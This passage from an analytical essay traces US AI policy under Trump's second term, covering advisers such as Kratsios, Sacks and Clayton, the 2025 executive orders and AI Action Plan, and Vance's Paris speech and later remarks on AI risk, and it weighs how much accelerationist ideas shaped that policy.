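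In Trump's second term, Kratsios became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a post that requires Senate confirmation. The director advises the president and coordinates research policy across agencies, most of which have far bigger budgets than his office. According to Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher, Trump told Kratsios to push into new fields of science and secure an "unrivaled" American lead in emerging technologies. Kratsios used similar language in April 2025, when he told an audience of technologists that AI would be central to a new "Golden Age of America", in a speech that a Republican official could have given in 2019.

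### Andreessen and the science council

In an article on the administration's factions, Hausenloy grouped Andreessen and his firm with Meta and Nvidia in an "accelerationist" camp. He wrote that in April 2025 this camp had more power over White House AI policy than the China hawks or the populist right, and he attributed much of that power to money. He wrote that when a senator visits Silicon Valley, people there commonly understand that the first dinner is a fundraiser hosted by Andreessen or Sacks. He also thought the camp used competition with China as an argument against regulation and would rely on it more as public worry grew.

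Andreessen had set out his views on AI risk in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the fear that AI might kill humanity a "category error", because AI is "math — code — computers" rather than a living thing with motives. But safety researchers' concern doesn't depend on AI being alive. They worry about software that pursues a badly chosen goal and can act on the world through other software, money or people.

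He had no formal role in the administration until 25 March 2026, when Trump appointed the first 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Franklin Roosevelt created the first such body in 1933, and George W. Bush gave it its present form in 2001, according to MeriTalk. Its members are outside volunteers who make recommendations, which the president may ignore. They can't write rules or spend public money.

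Trump made Sacks and Kratsios co-chairs. The list in White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) includes, besides Andreessen:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sergey Brin of Google and Larry Ellison of Oracle;
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, whose companies design AI chips;
- Fred Ehrsam, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase;
- David Friedberg, an investor who co-hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks.

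Taylor (2026) pointed out in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of the 13 were current or former chief executives of big technology companies, and that university scientists were nearly absent. FedScoop reported that the council could have up to 24 members and that more appointments would follow, so Trump could still correct the balance. But the roster represents the industry more than it represents e/acc. Zuckerberg and Ellison run the kind of giant company that the "Little Tech" essay presented as the rival of start-ups, and Huang wants to sell as many chips as he can to big companies and start-ups alike.

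The day after the announcement, Sacks said on Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended and that he was stepping down as czar. Reuters reported him saying that as co-chair he could make recommendations on a broader range of technology than AI. A senior White House adviser had just said that Sacks would keep his czar duties, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, but an official then confirmed to Mitchell that he was no longer czar.

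Losing the title weakened him less than it might have weakened another official, because his influence had rested on his access to Trump, which he kept. In May 2026, two months after stepping down, he helped persuade Trump to shelve an order on government review of new AI models.

### The *All-In* network

Sacks's podcast helped bring Trump and the technology investors together in 2024. By September 2026, Basu thought its circle was feeding "ideas and talent directly into the White House". Two of the show's four regular hosts, Sacks and Friedberg, sat on the science council. A third, Chamath Palihapitiya, was a possible choice for the next AI czar. Brad Gerstner, an investor who often filled in for an absent host, had helped conceive Trump Accounts, the government-backed investment accounts for children.

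Among people close to power, e/acc's vocabulary is also easiest to find on the podcast. After Coxon's warnings spread through Washington, the hosts spent much of an episode presenting the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Three days later Huang interrupted his interview at the show's live conference to take a call from Trump, who told a cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a hoax. The hosts and their audience may have picked up "doomer" from e/acc posters, directly or indirectly, but by 2026 the word was too common to show where a person's ideas came from.

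The hosts did not always agree with Trump. Jason Calacanis, the moderator, often criticised him over inflation and the war with Iran, although he shared the others' belief that AI would be revolutionary. In March, Sacks said the United States should "declare victory and get out" of that war. The White House disputed that one network had special influence. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, said Trump had always listened to a variety of experts, and he credited Trump's "open line of communication with tech leaders" with widening America's technological lead.

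Sacks also endorsed a campaign operation of more than $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections, built to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher regulation. A company filing in Utah later revealed the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI "red tape". *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that two of them, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, were senior executives at Craft Ventures. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a fundraiser who manages Vice President JD Vance's relations with donors.

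### The choice of Jay Clayton

On 19 September 2026 Trump announced that he would create an "AI Force", modeled on the Space Force from his first term, and appoint a new czar. He invited "High I.Q." people to apply. The news surprised his advisers, according to Curi. Her sources expected him to pick an experienced spokesman with ties to Silicon Valley who could improve AI's public image. She listed five possible candidates: Kupor, Krishnan, Palihapitiya, Michael and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The first three came from venture capital. People close to Sacks said he was unlikely to want the job again.

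On 4 October Trump passed over all of them and gave the role to Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, who would lead a new task force on AI. Clayton had no background in the technology industry. He had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*) and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He took over the intelligence agencies in 2026 after Tulsi Gabbard resigned.

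Clayton talked about AI differently from Sacks. Unlike the accelerationists, he thought its danger deserved the government's attention. At his confirmation hearing he called AI "not only an opportunity but a threat" and said that with anything that is both, "you better get your arms around it." But he agreed with the accelerationists that the US shouldn't slow down. After a White House lunch with AI executives, he said he didn't think anybody in the room should consider an American pause "a good strategy" (Lotz and Curi, 2026, *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

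The conflict-of-interest law may partly explain the appointment, which was therefore not necessarily a defeat for the investors. A venture capitalist might have had to sell valuable stakes before taking the job, and Curi had predicted that this could push Trump towards people already in government. But Kupor and Michael were in government too, so the law can't fully explain the choice. Trump's own account of his reasoning adds little. When Axios suggested Clayton's name to him, he answered that Clayton was "a good man. He's right here. That's a good idea."

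Kupor and Michael, allies of the investors, got seats on Clayton's task force alongside Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

### The White House after Susie Wiles

Clayton's group was to report to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had become more important to AI policy as Sacks and Krishnan withdrew. In June 2026 Axios described AI policy as scattered among several officials. Howard Lutnick at Commerce was using export controls against Anthropic. Scott Bessent at the Treasury was dealing with the worries of banks and other private companies, and Wiles had taken up his concerns about what Anthropic's newest model could do to the financial system. Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency, and Cairncross thought the Treasury was meddling. Lutnick,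 Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross all came from outside the a16z and *All-In* circles.

Accounts of Wiles's role differ. Axios wrote that she had not typically been involved in day-to-day AI policy. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*, published when she was no longer chief of staff, calls her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for the previous eight months and says she directed the many departments working on AI. Both accounts could be true if she settled disputes between departments and left the detail to others, or if her role grew after June. Either way, a political strategist with no known attachment to accelerationism held much of the authority that an AI czar would otherwise have had.

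She left that role days after the Republicans lost control of Congress. On 6 November Trump announced that she would move to his political operation and that Stephen Miller, his deputy chief of staff, would replace her the following Monday (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Less than two weeks later, Cairncross was also leaving. He wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before the Democrats took the Senate in January, according to *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026).

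Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, gives a less friendly account, in which Miller reportedly pushed for Cairncross to leave. Miller reportedly complained that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, an objection unrelated to how fast AI should be developed. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, took over as acting director.

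## The 2025 executive actions on AI and what they removed

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. In the new order's opening paragraph, reprinted in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he attacked diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but didn't explain what was wrong with the AI order. According to the Cato Institute's summary, he objected that the AI order regulated too much and held back American innovation.

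The revocation ended Biden's instructions, but the guidance and appointments agencies had already made in response stayed in place until somebody withdrew them. Trump therefore told the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the 78 documents. Because Biden's revoked AI order had amended a 2015 order on sanctions against hackers, Trump also wrote to the Speaker of the House in March to confirm that the national emergency behind the 2015 order was still in effect.

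### The reporting duty before and after

The revocation ended the requirement that companies training the largest models report to the Commerce Department. The companies gained less from this than the change suggests, because the department had not finalized its 2024 proposal for quarterly reports when Trump took office. Its estimate of the paperwork for 15 companies, the most it expected to cover, averaged about 333 hours a year each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

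The government probably lost more than the companies gained. It gave up its main legal means of requiring developers of the largest models to share safety test results. Biden had based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Trump left unchanged. As long as Congress keeps the law in force, another president could try to restore the requirement without new legislation.

### Executive Order 14179

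Three days later Trump signed an order solely about AI. In the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Some accounts credit this order with ending Biden's, including Pepper, in *White House Seeks Public Comment on U.S. AI Strategy*, but its text refers to Biden's order as already revoked. The new order dealt with what was left:

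- The president's science adviser, his AI and crypto adviser and his national security adviser were to review every action agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime.
- The same three officials had 180 days to give Trump an AI action plan.
- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise two Biden memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

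Trump told OMB to rewrite two memos but named no programme to close. More importantly, he changed who would decide which of Biden's AI measures survived. On 20 January he had given the review to his two domestic policy councils, but on 23 January he gave it to a group that included David Sacks, an e/acc-adjacent investor.

The order's wording has other origins, and none of it is distinctive of e/acc. Trump wanted AI dominance to promote economic competitiveness, national security and "human flourishing", a phrase from the 2024 Republican platform. He also called for AI free from "engineered social agendas". At his Iowa rally in 2023, he had similarly complained about censorship.

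### The April memos on government use of AI

OMB director Russell Vought issued the two replacement memos on 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. Federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules for the government's slow adoption of AI, according to the White House (2025). But the memos kept most of what Biden's officials had put in place.

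OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced Biden's memo on how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects in writing. If the agency can't meet the minimum standards, it must stop using the system.

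Small, short pilot projects are exempt from these rules if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and reconsider it every year.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) compares the new rules with Biden's. Biden's rules had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, which Vought merged. Vought's list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact left out election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. He also gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, whereas Biden's deadline had been 1 December 2024. The new memo was stricter in one respect, explicitly requiring agencies to disclose waivers to the public.

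Vought also kept the chief AI officers, whom at least 57 agencies had appointed by July 2024. The White House recast them as "change agents and AI advocates" in a fact sheet, according to MeriTalk. The Federation of American Scientists described the new approach as more flexible and driven more by the agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology told FedScoop that the core requirements survived "on paper" but that it was unclear how faithfully agencies would carry them out.

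This continuity exists partly because Trump could not revoke all of it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance of this kind, and a later law required agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems.

The other memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers purchasing. Brookings found that it kept Biden's principles of competition among suppliers and attention to risk. The memo also requires agencies to favour American products, and it added a rule that suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's consent. OMB memos bind agencies, not suppliers, so that rule binds a supplier only if the government writes it into the supplier's contract or into procurement regulations.

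### How the White House wrote the AI Action Plan

On 6 February, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios later led, asked the public what the action plan should contain. It received just over 10,000 comments. Dean Ball wrote most of the plan as a senior adviser in the office and left the government soon after its release. He described the process in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*.

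Ball said a few of the comments had been extremely useful, including some specific proposals on power for data centers. Dairy farmers also wrote in, but he dropped the idea of a section on agriculture because he had too few recommendations he felt sure of. He had done most of his research before joining the White House, and by late April the draft was about 75% similar to the final version, so the comments had limited time to change its direction.

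Normally, agencies comment on a whole draft before it goes to the president. Ball feared this would cause leaks and delay, so he sent each agency only the passages that concerned it. He ran between 20 and 40 small negotiations in parallel. When agencies wanted incompatible changes, he decided between them, because he "held the pen". He also used AI to predict their objections. White House offices saw the full draft about a month before publication, but agencies received it only at the last minute and could approve only their own parts.

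This method gave a few White House staff control over the balance of the plan, so their views matter to any claim about e/acc. Ball had argued in November 2024 that a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously, which a dedicated opponent of "doomers" would be unlikely to say. He never mentions Sacks or the venture investors when describing how he settled disputes. That may only reflect the interview's focus on procedure, since Sacks had formal responsibility for the plan and may have shaped it in conversations Ball didn't describe.

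Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed the plan. They held the three posts Trump had named in January. The plan came out on 23 July, one day after the 180-day deadline. Sacks's own podcast, *All-In*, and the Hill and Valley Forum hosted the launch in Washington, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. The podcast's role shows how close the investors were to Trump, but not who wrote the policy.

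In launch statements reproduced by the White House (2025), Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" and Sacks spoke of putting American workers at the centre. They appealed to national strength and to the party's voters.

### What the plan granted and refused

The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Ball said it had more than 90 recommendations, while American Action Forum's *The AI Action Plan* counted 103. Ball called the plan a "should" document with no "shalls", meaning it imposed no legal duty on any agency. An agency that ignored a recommendation risked only a call from the White House chief of staff.

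In its section on removing "red tape", the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA's copy, 2025) recommends that the government look for federal rules that hinder AI. It also recommends that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, review its Biden-era investigations and try to change past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Other parts of the plan give the government more to do, including public investment in robotics and automated laboratories, retraining for displaced workers, new export controls and continued testing of advanced models. In his 2022 notes, Verdon would have left most of those tasks to markets.

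In their 2024 essay "Little Tech", Andreessen and Horowitz wanted automated factories, more nuclear power and a better deal for start-ups, and the plan includes all three in some form. Many start-ups can't afford the long contracts that big cloud companies demand for large amounts of computing power, so the plan recommends that the government help build a market where start-ups could buy computing power as traders buy commodities, for immediate use or for a later date.

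The plan also favours open-weight models, because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider. a16z had good reason to like this policy. It was only a modest change from the Biden administration, whose officials had declined to restrict such models.

Other requests failed. The two founders had asked for more high-skilled immigration, but the plan's chapters on workers deal with training Americans. In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. It also asked for a secure right to train models on copyrighted material. The plan discouraged federal funding for states with burdensome AI rules but said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Its recommendations don't mention copyright.

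OpenAI did get support for more power generation, wider government use of AI and exports of American technology, which all suited a president who wanted American dominance. The industry mostly failed where other groups in Trump's coalition, such as opponents of immigration and defenders of states' rights, had reasons to object. A match between a company's letter and the plan is weak evidence that lobbying shaped the plan, since Ball had settled much of his thinking before he arrived.

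### The July order on data center permits

Trump also signed three executive orders on the day of the launch. One dealt with "woke AI" in government purchases and another with exports of American AI. The third directed agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centers and the power lines and other equipment they need.

The main obstacle was environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they fund or approve, which can take years. Trump's order and the plan both relied on "categorical exclusions", which exempt classes of project that normally cause no significant harm from the detailed study. Both also called for wider use of FAST-41, a scheme in which agencies coordinate their reviews of a large project on a public timetable. A further proposal was a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act, so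 that developers wouldn't have to apply individually for similar work.

The order revoked Biden's order on AI infrastructure, according to the notes to the US Code published by Counsel Stack. Biden had signed that order on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, to make federal sites available for data centers. Trump did not include it among the orders he revoked in January, so it stayed in effect for another six months.

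Ball thought Biden's order put too much weight on federal land. He said land wasn't the main shortage, and he distrusted the government as a landlord because a later administration could put whatever terms it liked in a lease. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had wanted developers to accept conditions such as stronger cybersecurity in exchange for sites. Its staff also argued that one authority could handle all the approvals on federal land. The White House sided with Ball, but developers could still seek federal sites. In September, the Department of Energy invited proposals for data centers at its Idaho laboratory and required each one to include a security plan.

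Faster permitting is deregulation in the ordinary sense, because private builders face fewer environmental checks. Changing the rules takes time, though. When Senator Tammy Baldwin asked how data centers would affect the Great Lakes, Kratsios replied that changes to the clean water rules would go through public notice and comment, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). Accelerationists want more energy and computing power, but Biden had also tried to get data centers built faster.

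### How much regulation there was to remove

Supporters of the January revocation believed it had prevented heavier regulation. At the same hearing, Senator Ted Budd said many had feared that Biden's order was a "European styled" approach that would suffocate start-ups. The order did contain the beginnings of wider regulation, in its plans for cloud companies and critical infrastructure. Investors fund companies that may take ten years to pay off, so they care about the rules they expect as well as those in force.

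The FTC review could also have direct effects, because an FTC order legally binds a named company and cancelling it removes that duty. Agencies could help AI companies a great deal by relaxing general rules on medical devices or vehicles, which officials wrote assuming that a human doctor or driver was in charge.

White House documents support the opposing view that there was little federal AI regulation to remove. In the Action Plan, Trump's advisers wrote that Biden's order had "foreshadowed" an onerous regime, which implies that the regime did not yet exist. In September 2025 Kratsios's office asked the public to identify federal rules that held AI back. The request (Federal Register, 2025) has a category for rules that directly target AI and are "a major hindrance" to it. The only example for that category is guidance that stops federal workers from using AI on their office computers.

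The request drew 793 comments, far fewer than the Action Plan had. Although Kratsios's office had asked about federal rules, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the largest American business lobby, also warned about the more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year. *Artificial intelligence policy, the Trump Administration, and federalism*, by Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, concludes that national AI policy has remained weak under Trump, Biden and Trump again, and that states play the central role.

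Kratsios's office wrote in the same request that realizing the benefits of AI "cannot be done through complete de-regulation" and that good rules help the public trust the technology. Kratsios presented the Action Plan to the senators as a continuation of the AI initiative from Trump's first term, and recalled that Congress had written much of the 2019 order into law the following year. He wanted Congress to act again, because "there is only so much that the Executive Branch can do on its own." That history makes the 2025 programme look more like a return to earlier Republican policy than a new doctrine.

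Alondra Nelson, who helped run the White House science office under Biden, rejects the word "deregulation" and, in *The mirage of AI deregulation* (2026), calls Trump's approach one of the most interventionist in a generation. She said in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026) that the administration had weakened the agencies that police fraud, monopoly and discrimination while steering the industry by other means, including trade policy and the purchase of a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

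She is a former Biden official with a record to defend. A government can also hold shares in Intel without imposing any safety duty on the companies that train large AI models. Federal rules for those companies did become lighter in 2025, but only slightly, because Biden had imposed so few.

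## Vice President Vance's Paris speech and AI summit diplomacy

On 11 February 2025, nineteen days after Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan, Vice President JD Vance presented foreign governments with the administration's approach to AI at a summit in Paris. There is no record of Vance, a former venture capitalist, identifying as e/acc. He told world leaders much of what accelerationists wanted them to hear, but he also made some promises that accelerationists had not asked for.

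### From safety to action

The Paris summit was the third in a series of international AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea the second in Seoul in May 2024, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). Both concentrated on safety, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the first as a closed event about AI's risks. France, with India as co-host, named its meeting the AI Action Summit. India held the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the series to take place in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). It admitted 300,000 people, and *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

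France had changed the agenda before Vance spoke. President Emmanuel Macron's main themes were innovation, investment, sustainability and wide access to AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025). The Associated Press reported in *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) that French organisers hoped to attract money to European AI companies. To promote France's nuclear power, Macron joked that the country would "plug, baby, plug" rather than "drill, baby, drill".

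Diplomats had also settled the summit's joint statement in advance. All the EU delegations had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). In the text, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories said they wanted to bridge "digital divides" and speed up progress towards the UN's development goals. They listed safety among the qualities AI should have, alongside being ethical and "human-centric". The broadcaster NPR, introducing a report from Paris by Shivaram (2025), said the summit was becoming "less and less about safety".

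France had already added other goals to the summits alongside safety, so Vance didn't cause their move away from it. But he went further than France by telling the governments in the hall that their concern with safety was holding AI back.

### What Vance told the summit

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes, according to the transcript, *Remarks* (Vance, 2025). Near the start, he said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. He then said that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would keep AI on a "pro-worker growth path".

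The passages on safety and regulation in Vance's speech are the closest to accelerationist writing. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", Vance said, but by building power plants and chip factories. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto had called intelligence and energy the "cornerstone resources" of progress, a passage that Metcalf quotes. Vance likewise said that AI could not take off without new energy infrastructure. But Republicans had wanted more power stations for their own reasons, and Vance used none of e/acc's vocabulary, such as "decels" or "techno-capital".

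Vance said American laws would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field". Andreessen and Horowitz had named their political programme "Little Tech" seven months earlier. The shared phrase is a better sign of influence than any general praise of innovation, but it connects the speech more to their venture capital firm's lobbying than to the online movement. Vance could also have picked it up during his own years among investors.

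Vance's warning about incumbents also draws on an argument older than e/acc. He told his audience that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies that already led the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. A rule with a fixed cost does weigh more heavily on a small company than on a large one. Economists had been making this argument about regulated industries for decades before Andreessen put "regulatory capture" on his list of enemies.

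The argument also fits awkwardly with what he said about Europe. He complained that "many of our most productive tech companies" had to comply with the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes online platforms police illegal and harmful content. Here he was defending the same large incumbents whose motives he had told governments to distrust. He also objected to the cost that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, imposes on smaller firms, some of which block European users. Neither law is mainly about AI, and Vance never named the EU's AI Act. His statement that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its companies was a trade complaint that would have applied equally to social media or search.

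Vance repeated what Trump had been saying about bias and censorship since his 2023 rally in Iowa. He mocked AI image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would never restrict citizens' free speech. He then said that "hostile foreign adversaries" use AI to rewrite history and to watch and censor their citizens. He did not name China, but he warned about subsidised cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian regimes, and said that partnership with such a regime meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He promised to protect American chips from theft and to "close pathways" by which adversaries could acquire dangerous AI.

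A China hawk could have written that passage. Andreessen's manifesto also calls for American strength, but closing pathways means the government decides who may have a technology, and nothing in Verdon's 2022 notes supports that.

### The promise to workers

Vance ended his argument by discussing American workers, and this part of the speech has little to do with e/acc or with older Republican policy on technology. He said AI "will never replace human beings" and that he expected it to make workers more productive and bring them higher wages and better benefits. Andreessen could have agreed with these forecasts, but Vance also made commitments. He said the administration would guarantee workers "a seat at the table" in every major federal policy decision, and that government, business and labour organisations were obliged to work together as AI created new industries. He tied all this to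 a "worker first approach to immigration", whereas Andreessen and Horowitz had asked for more skilled immigrants.

An e/acc purist would find Vance's promise of a guaranteed seat for workers hard to accept, because workers could use it to protect existing jobs from the market. Free-market Republicans would object for much the same reason. The promise makes more sense as an appeal to the populist voters who had elected Trump. It was also vague, since Vance didn't explain who would represent the workers or what they could block.

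Vance closed with a story about a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and that AI was similar. He thus conceded that people could misuse AI, and he added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window". But the comparison leaves out the possibility that most worries safety researchers, which is that AI could act without a person controlling it.

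### The declaration and the reactions

The United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement. ThePrint counted 58 countries among the signatories, as well as the EU and the African Union. China also signed, according to *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). Vance didn't mention the statement in his speech, but the speech is the closest thing to an American explanation for not signing. He wanted international regulation that fosters AI "rather than strangles it". The statement's title, which called for "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI, was also unlikely to appeal to an administration that had attacked diversity programmes and "climate extremism" on its first day.

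Britain also refused to sign the statement, but for almost the opposite reasons. Its government said that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address the harder questions about national security. It wanted fuller treatment of a subject that Vance had told the summit to stop dwelling on.

Some people who worried about AI's dangers were also disappointed with the summit, and objected to Macron's agenda as much as to Vance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a missed opportunity and wanted the next summit to give more attention to security risks and economic disruption. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who leads an international panel on AI safety, thought that leaders had not taken the risks seriously enough.

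Vance "made waves" with European officials, according to Deseret News (2025). The Associated Press (2025) described a three-way split between a hands-off America, a Europe tightening its rules and a China expanding through state-backed companies. Europe and America were closer than that suggests. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that AI had to be safe and earn public confidence, but she also promised to cut red tape.

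Users of the e/acc label had obvious reasons to like the speech, but organisations much older than the movement could also recognise their own existing positions in it. The R Street Institute, in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, praised it as a vision of "permissionless innovation", a phrase free-market writers had used for years before e/acc existed. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI mainly as a safety issue. Hodges (2025), whose *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* appeared in the conservative Daily Signal, took the speech as a warning to the EU, Big Tech and the Chinese Communist Party.

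### The American position in New Delhi

A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the US delegation to New Delhi. Jacob Helberg, now an under secretary of state, whose network had prepared a draft order against Biden's AI rules in 2024, went with him, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios credited Vance with trying to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He welcomed the summits' progress from safety to action to impact, but suspected that the change was mostly "cosmetic", because too many international bodies still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that fear had already kept the world from using nuclear power fully and could also keep it from using AI fully. He repeated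 Vance's point about incumbents and added that a focus on "speculative risks" would shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

Kratsios went further than Vance on international rules. Vance had asked in Paris for better "international regulatory regimes", but Kratsios said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said governance must be local, and urged other countries to seek "AI sovereignty" by buying American technology and running it within their own borders.

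To help them do so, Kratsios announced several government programmes. The Commerce Department would include other countries' leading AI companies in American export packages. A new branch of the Peace Corps would send technical volunteers, and the Treasury was starting a fund at the World Bank. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, would help develop standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Accelerationists might welcome faster adoption, but public loans and state-backed "national champions" are industrial policy, which is harder to reconcile with e/acc. Kratsios also accepted that people would not trust AI without some rules to protect them, and he preferred separate rules for each use or industry.

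The United States then signed the Delhi summit's declaration, along with China, the EU and the rest of the G7. Brookings found this noteworthy after the refusal in Paris and suggested that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement wasn't binding either. The focus had also changed since Paris, with the Delhi signatories concentrating on spreading AI's economic benefits, and Kratsios had come to sell American AI to many of the same governments.

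### Vance on AI risk after Paris

Vance was still suspicious of companies that ask for regulation long after his Paris speech. On 14 September 2026 he told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about leading AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and compared their requests to a Trojan horse. He did not name the companies or explain what they stood to gain, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026).

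But Vance had become more willing to admit that AI carried risks. When reporters asked him about recent concerns over those risks and about calls for a pause, he replied, "It's something that we're concerned by." He didn't endorse a pause, and pointed to the race with China. On the same day, Trump called the concerns a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy", as Global News reported in *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026).

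Later that month, after a White House meeting with technology executives, he complained about "doomerism" and said a robot takeover like the one in the *Terminator* films was "just not gonna happen". But he also called hacking "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He wanted the government to rely first on better cyber defences, competition and product liability, and to add further rules only if those failed. Product liability law gives companies a reason to be careful, because people harmed by a faulty product can sue its maker.

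In Paris, Vance had offered no comparable way to make developers careful. Liability is less useful against a disaster too large for the company to pay for, which is when safety researchers most want rules in advance. Vance allowed that regulation "can actually make us safer" if officials design it carefully. A few days later he compared the excitement over AI and the attempts to regulate it with the official response to Covid-19, according to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026).

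Some of Vance's other objections to AI were moral and religious. In May 2026 he told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make "decisions over life and death". On a Christian podcast that September, he said he saw "spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies and was uncomfortable that people had held a burial ceremony for a retired model (Lotz 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). He called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Verdon, a post-humanist, would have little reason to share Vance's discomfort.

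Vance's position changed most on workers. In Paris, he had expected AI to raise their wages. On 1 December 2026, at Samford University in Alabama, he warned that AI could produce extreme wealth inequality, according to RIA Novosti's *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026). Infox.ru's *Вэнс* (2026) reported that he feared AI might turn Americans into something like wage slaves in their own country.

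*JD Vance soft-launches 2028 presidential bid* (Wolfram, 2026) presents the speech as a break with the White House on both tariffs and AI. That seems overstated, at least on tariffs. ABC News' *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) reports that he defended them that day. Vance spoke four weeks after Republicans lost Congress, while he was considering a run for president, and told his party that voters had found too many Republicans indifferent to their struggles. He therefore had good reason to talk about AI and wages, whether or not his own expectations had changed.

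## AI safety recast as censorship, "woke AI" and a hoax

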